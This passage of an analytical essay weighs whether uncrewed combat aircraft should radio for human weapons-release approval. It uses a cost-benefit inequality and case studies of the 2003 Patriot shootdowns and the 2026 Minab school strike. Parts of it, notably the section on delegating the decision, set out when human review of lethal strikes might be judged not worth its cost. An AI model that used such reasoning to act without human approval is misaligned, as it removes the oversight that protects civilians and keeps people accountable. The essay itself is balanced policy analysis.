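| Information for the decision | Intelligence, maps and advice | The fighter's sensors and recent broadcasts | Depends on who answers |
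| Likely reason for a late answer | Inattention or referral | The pilot is fighting or evading | The same human delays, plus a fault in the relay |

The relay aircraft can also carry the person who approves weapons release. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* reports that an Australian MQ-28 shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 in a test on 8 December 2025. Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* (2025) adds that the MQ-28 worked with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, a large radar aircraft with a crew of mission specialists. Someone aboard an E-7A could review requests without also having to fly a fighter. But the E-7A has no stealth and emits powerful radar signals, so it has to stay far from the defences, and an enemy has good reason to attack it.

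Each added link can also fail. If a request passes from the aircraft to a relay, then to a satellite and then to the ground, and each link independently works 95 per cent of the time, the request arrives 86 per cent of the time. The reply has to come back along the same chain.

General Atomics also proposes that uncrewed aircraft stay quiet by default and "burst-transmit only when necessary". The aircraft would alert the formation only when it detected particular military units under conditions that people had specified before the flight. A human pilot or commander would still authorise any weapons release. This fits emissions control well in principle, but in the same article aircraft fall back on signals sent "in all directions" when satellites fail, which would undo much of the benefit. The article also mentions laser links, which distant radio jammers can't disrupt but cloud can block.

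The conditions determine how often the aircraft breaks radio silence and what the pilot sees. Suppose it passes 200 vehicles, two of which are missile launchers, and its software recognises 95 per cent of launchers but mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for them. It will send about six requests on average, four of them about the wrong vehicle. A stricter condition would prevent most of those transmissions, but the aircraft would miss more launchers, and the pilot would never hear about them.

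## Whether asking is worth its cost

If the defenders intercept a request for weapons release, they may shoot down the aircraft that sent it. The attacker may lose only surprise, if the defenders realise that something is coming and the launcher's crew drives off. Even if nobody intercepts the request, the attacker can lose a valid target because the reply comes too late or never arrives. The request can also endanger other aircraft. A pilot who replies may reveal their own fighter, and jets that planned to follow through a gap in the defences may meet alert crews and a launcher that the first aircraft failed to destroy.

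A request gives a reviewer the chance to recognise that the supposed launcher is a fuel lorry, or to notice a bus parked beside a real one. The reviewer may also know that orders have changed, for instance because of a ceasefire, although the aircraft could receive that news by broadcast without making a request. A request also makes a named person answerable for the particular attack, as well as for the rules that allowed it.

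### A simple comparison

Most of this fits into one inequality, which compares asking about a newly found target with attacking it without asking. Asking pays when

$$q\,d\,C > r\,L + s\,(1-q)\,V$$

On the left, q is the chance that the proposed attack is wrong, d is the share of wrong attacks that the reviewer catches, and C is the harm from a wrong strike. On the right, r is the added chance of losing the aircraft, L is the harm from that loss, s is the chance that asking loses a valid strike, and V is the value of a valid strike. Lost surprise adds to r if the defenders shoot and to s if they leave.

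Suppose 5 per cent of proposed attacks are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those. Asking then prevents a wrong strike in 3 per cent of cases, but it adds a 2 per cent chance of losing the aircraft and loses 10 per cent of valid strikes. If the aircraft and a successful strike are each worth 1, asking loses 0.115 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong strike is more than about 3.8 times the value of a successful one. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of errors, perhaps because the request was too short to include much detail, the threshold rises to about 7.7 times.

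The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Asking pays if a wrong strike costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 successful strikes |
| 1% of proposed attacks are wrong | 20 |
| 20% of proposed attacks are wrong | 0.8 |
| Asking loses 30% of valid strikes | 10 |
| Asking adds a 10% chance of losing the aircraft | 6.5 |

In the original example, more than four-fifths of the threshold comes from lost strikes. A radio that nobody could intercept would lower the threshold only from 3.8 to 3.2, while halving the share of lost strikes would lower it to about 2.3. For an aircraft worth this little, a faster and more reliable reply therefore helps more than a stealthier request. If the aircraft is worth ten successful strikes, the stealthier request helps more, because the threshold is then 9.8 and most of it comes from the risk to the aircraft. Danger to others also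 counts, and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing a crewed fighter worth 20 strikes would raise the original threshold to about 7.2.

The attacker can also leave the new target alone. This neither gains nor risks anything, so it is the best choice when a wrong strike would be bad enough.

| Share of errors caught | Attack without asking | Ask | Leave the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | C below 3.8 | C from 3.8 to 42 | C above 42 |
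| 30% | C below 7.7 | C from 7.7 to 24 | C above 24 |
| 10% | C below 19 | Never | C above 19 |

The last row shows that a poor check isn't worth a transmission at any value of C. Asking can be the best choice only if

$$d > s + \frac{r\,L}{(1-q)\,V}$$

The reviewer therefore has to catch a larger share of the wrong attacks than the share of valid attacks lost by asking, with a small margin to offset the risk to the aircraft. In the example, the reviewer must catch at least 12 per cent of the wrong attacks. A reviewer who sees only coordinates and a label might not reach even this low threshold.

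### What the sum leaves out

Nobody has published values for most of these inputs, and the available figures measure something slightly different. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These rates don't measure how often an aircraft would propose a wrong attack, because it can ignore any object it can't identify confidently. Software has also improved a great deal since then.

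The inputs also affect one another. As software improves, its obvious mistakes disappear first, so q falls, but the remaining errors are probably harder for a person to catch, so d may fall too. Wrong refusals count towards s, so a more suspicious reviewer raises both d and s. If extra suspicion raises the share of errors caught from 60 to 80 per cent but also raises the share of valid strikes lost from 10 to 20 per cent, it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong strike exceeds the value of 9.5 successful ones.

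An aircraft need not ask about every target. Suppose its software is wrong about 1 per cent of the targets it marks as clear and 20 per cent of those it marks as doubtful, and that it marks four in five as clear. The overall error rate is still about 5 per cent. If one wrong strike outweighs five successful ones, asking is worthwhile only for the doubtful targets, which avoids 80 per cent of the transmissions needed to ask about every target. This works only if the targets marked as doubtful are the ones the software is more likely to get wrong. It gives no protection against an error that the software marks as clear and that everyone involved also accepts as correct.

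Some attacks require a human check whatever the calculation shows, because of the legal duty to take precautions or because national policy demands it. In those cases, a commander facing a high threshold must still keep the check, but has reason to reconsider whether to fly the mission, or to fly it with a pilot close enough to answer quickly.

The inequality also omits the value of having someone answerable for the decision. That value is hard to quantify, and a request doesn't always secure it. A reviewer who gets ten seconds and a blurred picture may be blamed for a mistake they had no real chance of catching.

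### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and the other was a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the Patriot system had classified one jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

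The board found that the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. It also found that batteries received little information from other radars, and that some had only a weak connection to their own headquarters. The operating protocol was also largely automatic, and crews had learned in training to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot officers mainly to watch for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated.

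Investigators agree much less about which of these failures mattered most. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The British defence ministry blamed the Tornado case on a system error linked to the aircraft's identification equipment, but also described the American crew as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an Army psychologist who later worked on keeping Patriot crews alert, attributes the shootdowns to a mixture of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors, who developed the software without enough contact with the soldiers who would use it.

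A rare error did so much damage partly because there were far more friendly flights than missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate per observation was likely to produce a few false targets. Patriots engaged two friendly jets along with the nine missiles, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The q in the inequality is this fraction, which can be high even when the software classifies almost every observation correctly.

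Human approval did not prevent the shootdowns. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes the Patriot as automated with a human override. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the Navy case under a title saying the pilot was killed "upon approval to fire". A second officer looking at the same display would probably also have approved the shot. Someone who could see the wider air traffic, or speak to the pilot, would have had a much better chance of stopping it. The Army briefing recommended such direct contact between controllers and aircraft.

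A radio call to request weapons release takes time that a battery under attack by real ballistic missiles may not have. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, but it recommended more operator control because the war in Iraq had not involved such attacks.

The board also mentions an incident in which the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Of the three incidents, this is the closest to an uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences, and a late check might well have prevented it. Anyone with a current map of friendly batteries could have refused the attack from the coordinates alone, so the request could have been very short. A map carried on the aircraft could also have been enough, if the battery hadn't moved since take-off.

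### The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its full investigation by 26 November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from leaks.

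Those leaks describe an error that was years old. American records listed the site as an Iranian naval facility, but *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) points out that it had been a school for at least a decade, as commercial satellite pictures and public maps showed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old. If Orenstein's dates are right, the reviewers missed that this imagery already showed a school.

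Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about outdated intelligence and approved the strikes. Two of his sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts appeared inside the software that staff used to develop targets.

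An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump accepted that old intelligence might have been to blame, but questioned the published evidence and doubted that any report could be conclusive. AI's role is also unclear. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Orenstein thinks such a tool may have passed on the old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI may have amplified the faulty intelligence without creating it.

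One more approval based on the same database would almost certainly have changed nothing. Orenstein makes this point about military lawyers, whose review of the target would have relied on the same stale data and missed the error too. In the inequality, such a reviewer has a d close to zero. If d is 5 per cent, asking is better than attacking without asking only when a wrong strike does at least as much harm as 46 successful strikes do good, and when the harm is that great, leaving the target alone is better than either.

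A reviewer with independent information could have done more. An automatic comparison with a public map, which some targeting experts now propose, might have flagged a problem in seconds. A picture taken during the approach might have shown children outside, or only a roof. Because the target was a fixed building, commanders could have checked it in the weeks beforehand without anyone breaking radio silence.

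A late decision might have saved lives at one point, after the first missile struck the compound. Orenstein writes that two more hit it while surviving children were sheltering inside. Investigators would have to establish whether anyone looked at the results of the first strike before the other missiles arrived. If the later missiles were pre-programmed, another signature on the target list would not have helped, but a person with a live view of the compound and the authority to stop them could have.

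Larry Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot cases and later founded a centre on military autonomy at CNA. He told Newsweek that civilian harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether someone checks the answer afterwards. Those checks would also supply values for q and d. According to Cohen, the Pentagon had not ordered the standard final intelligence review in the Minab case by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

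### The case for delegating the decision

An air force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) reports that officials including Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, accept that the West would find it harder to maintain human supervision if enemy aircraft were fully autonomous. The Turkish manufacturer Baykar wants its uncrewed jet, the Kizilelma, eventually to patrol and intercept by itself in designated airspace, including deciding whether to launch missiles. In November 2025 a Kizilelma shot down a jet-powered target using its own radar, although according to The Strategist someone in an accompanying F-16 most likely authorised the shot.

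Letting the aircraft fire without asking makes most sense over the open sea, where few of the aircraft that come within range may be civilian and a target can escape in seconds. If 1 per cent of proposed attacks are wrong and asking loses 30 per cent of valid ones, with the other values as before, a wrong strike has to outweigh about 53 successful ones before asking is the better choice. A person has still decided the area and the hours in which the aircraft may shoot.

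The usual objection is that such an area can be as wrong as a target list. An airliner may stray into it, or a damaged friendly jet may take a short cut home through it. The Patriot cases illustrate the risk, because the software was operating among thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. A lost strike matters more against a fast opponent, but the opponent's speed doesn't make one's own software better at telling friend from enemy.

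Supporters of delegation can also argue that human review under pressure is often a formality. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that operators in the Iran war had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that once a weapon is in service, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. If so, a commander who risks an aircraft to get a ten-second approval may gain very little.

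Neither source draws that conclusion. Feldstein worries about losing human control, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants officials to certify systems before awarding a contract. Their evidence supports doing much of the human work earlier, when there is time to question the data. It supports removing the last decision only if that earlier work also covers whatever the aircraft finds in flight.

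### The case for keeping it human

Moscioni, a former Navy pilot of electronic-warfare jets, argues for keeping a person in the decision in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025). He cites the difficulty of trusting the software, its errors and delays, and ethical objections. He describes DARPA's proposed division of labour, in which a human may choose and rank the targets while the software handles the manoeuvring. An AI agent had already decisively beaten a skilled pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfights, but those contests tested how well it fought an opponent known to be hostile, which is a different skill from identifying a lorry in a village.

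Moscioni's technical objections will probably weaken as the software improves, but Orenstein's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the software's quality. He holds that the legal duty to verify a target can't pass to an algorithm, and that a human must remain accountable "at the point of approval". For Minab, he considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge under American military law because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. Investigators would still have to tie the failure to a particular person.

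Supporters of delegation can rightly say that the officers who set the aircraft's limits remain accountable for them. This accountability seems sufficient for a narrow limit, such as one launcher on one hill before noon, but it gets weaker as the limits get broader. An officer who allowed attacks on any launcher in a province may not have been obviously negligent, even if the software later mistakes a school bus for a launcher.

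Ukrainian companies have unusually strong reasons to want weapons that need no radio link, because jamming is routine in their war. Yet drone makers there told Air Force Times that automatic targeting was still too risky. One interviewee said it would find fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. This concern involves missed targets as well as civilian harm, so it should matter somewhat even to a commander who cares only about military results.

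People who want to keep a human involved disagree about how. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, defends a human "on the loop", whose veto is of little use if the aircraft is silent. The Australian MQ-28 test of December 2025 was stricter. According to The Strategist, the crew of the F/A-18F found and identified the target and passed the data to the other aircraft, and the MQ-28 fired after an operator aboard the E-7A gave permission. This avoided much of the radio problem because the data came from a crewed fighter, so the MQ-28 didn't have to send a picture.

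### Missions that cannot afford a request

If an aircraft can't radio for permission to fire without being shot down, its commander can limit it to targets approved in advance. The aircraft could still photograph a new launcher and report it after leaving the defended area, and a person could then decide whether to send another attack. Radio silence therefore doesn't force a choice between losing the aircraft and letting software decide whether to fire.

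This answer has a serious drawback when most of the valuable targets are mobile, because the new launcher may be gone by the time the second attack arrives, or may have shot down another aircraft in the meantime. Some commanders will consider this reason enough to grant wider authority. But they would have to accept that, with the values used above, attacking without asking does more harm than good once the harm from a wrong strike outweighs the benefit of 19 successful ones, however the enemy's defences affect the radio link.

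Early approval can also fail badly, as it did at Minab. But a check before take-off exposes no aircraft, and it can take hours and draw on many sources. The reviewer can check when each piece of evidence was collected, compare the site with a public map, and ask an analyst who hasn't seen the original classification what the building is. This kind of review also needs staff. ProPublica describes a Pentagon programme of about 200 people whose plans included mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Pentagon wound it down in 2025, the year before the Minab strike.
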